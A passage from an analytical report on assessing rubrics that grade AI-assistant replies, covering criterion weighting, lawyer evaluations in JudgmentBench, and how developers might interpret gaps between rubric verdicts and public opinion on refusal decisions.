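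The main reason for caution is that the panel's five members are one model in five roles, so the low correlation measures disagreement between human experts and a simulation, and either could be wrong. Five yes-or-no votes also produce many ties. The rubrics grade finished work and don't cover what an assistant should do with a risky request. Another result depends less on the panel's judgment. When Aich and colleagues moved points from essential criteria to the others without changing the wording, 16 of their 17 measures of a rubric's text and coverage stayed the same, so a reviewer who reads only the criteria will not notice bad weights.

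Better weights can improve a rubric's predictions somewhat. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, had a model compare criteria two at a time and say which mattered more for a particular prompt. A criterion that wins a comparison should get α times the weight of the one that loses. With α = 2 and three criteria, where the first beats both others and the second beats the third, the comparisons form the matrix

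| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of the comparison matrix, the set that best reconciles the comparisons under this method. Here they are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, for example by ranking the third criterion above the first, the model reviews them.

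On six sets of paired replies with known preferences, these weights identified the preferred reply 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. The largest gain was from 72.0 to 76.2 percent. Asking the model for all the weights at once helped less, and on two sets it did slightly worse than equal weights. The gains are modest, as they were in the work on search results described earlier, where equal weights did almost as well.

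The weights may matter more in training, where a model repeatedly adjusts to whatever earns points. When Yang, Pan and colleagues trained three small models on the scores, win rates in one automated comparison test were 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points higher with the new weights than with equal weights. But the new weights came from a model's estimate of what is important, and, like the points in CoVal, they apply to the qualities of a reply and not to facts about the person asking.

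A rubric can also miss differences in quality that its graders see. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had prompted a model to answer each task at three levels of quality. When lawyers scored the answers with expert-written rubrics, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.150. It rose to 0.908 when lawyers instead chose the better of two answers, which took less than half the time.

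A single comparison was much less reliable than the high correlation suggests, because that correlation came from combining many comparisons. Single comparisons agreed with the intended order 66.9 percent of the time, against 54.2 percent for rubric scores. The intended order is also only as good as the prompts behind it, although a lawyer with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic. AI graders showed the same pattern, so tired or careless lawyers probably don't explain it.

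A mismatch between a rubric and the public may therefore come from something the rubric leaves out, which adjusting its points won't fix. The developer can ask graders to choose between the two replies without the rubric. If their choices resemble the public's but their rubric scores don't, the problem is in the rubric's text rather than the graders.

### Whose mistake is a mismatch?

Even if a sound comparison shows that a rubric gives severity far more weight than the public does, researchers and developers disagree about what the gap implies. Mitic and colleagues treat such gaps as a failure to supply what people want. OpenAI treats public verdicts as one consideration among several. Its reviewers also asked whether a permissive rule could enable large-scale manipulation and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent.

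The least controversial explanation for a gap between the rubric and respondents is a faulty rubric. Its writers may never have meant severe harm to be a condition of every refusal. They can settle this by reading case 6, in which a 15-year-old wants a confrontation, and saying what the assistant should do before they see the rubric's verdict. If they say it should refuse, the rubric's text doesn't match their intention. The researcher should also have a second grader apply the same rubric. If the two graders produce different effects, the wording is ambiguous, and the writers should clarify it before changing any weights. A repair succeeds if it closes the gap on requests the writers haven't seen.

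The public may also lack information. OpenAI says that its participants judged prompts one at a time, without having to consider what would happen if many people used the same kind of persuasion. This explanation is plausible, and a researcher can test it by telling a random half of the respondents that a campaign could send a different message to each of a million voters. If their verdicts move toward the Model Spec, missing information explains at least part of the gap. If nothing changes, the developer has to give some other reason.

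The developer shouldn't be the only one to choose these facts, because one-sided information will push people toward the rubric whether or not it is right. For the address request, respondents who learn how often such searches end in violence should also learn how many honest people a strict rule would turn away. Respondents may also know something the rubric's writers don't, such as how easily anyone can find an address without an assistant.

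The hardest explanation to test is that the rubric is right to depart from the majority. A developer might give severity extra weight to protect people who are being stalked. Suppose these people make up 3 percent of respondents and severity changes their verdicts by 0.70, close to the rubric's 0.75. If severity changes everyone else's verdicts by 0.18, the overall effect is still about 0.20, which hides how differently this group weighs it. A separate sample of people who have been stalked would reveal the difference. If they weighed severity much as others do, the developer could no longer claim to represent their view.

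A clear result from that sample shows that the people at risk want the protection, but it doesn't prove the departure justified. The developer still needs evidence that refusing protects them and an argument that the benefit is worth the burden on honest users. Verdicts can't supply that argument, but researchers can use them to learn who would accept it by giving it to some respondents and the opposing argument to others.

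Developers also have reasons to depart from public verdicts that are unrelated to minorities. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists among its goals preventing serious harm to users or others and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. Either goal might lead to a stricter rule on addresses, and the public may accept one reason but not the other. A developer who departs from public verdicts should say which reason applies. Preferably, the developer should also write down the protected group and the intended weight before seeing the survey results, because almost any mismatch can be presented as a principle afterwards.

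Some disagreements don't need a single answer. Mitic and colleagues propose offering people a choice of assistants with different priorities. They calculate that two, one devoted entirely to honesty and one to autonomy, would suit their participants better than all 23 existing models. They note that this result depends on how they measure fit, which is to multiply a person's share for each value by the assistant's share and add up the products. Take someone whose shares are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. An assistant with exactly the same shares scores

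0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.225

while an assistant that cares only about the first value scores 0.30. By this measure, an assistant that weighs things exactly as the person does is worse than one that ignores four of the five values. A developer who wants to match people's weights should measure the distance between the two sets of shares instead.

User choice also works better for some features than for others. Users who dislike warnings can turn them off without affecting anyone else. But a developer can't settle the weight of severity by letting each user set it, because the harm may fall on someone who has no say in which assistant the user picks, such as a person whose address the user wants.
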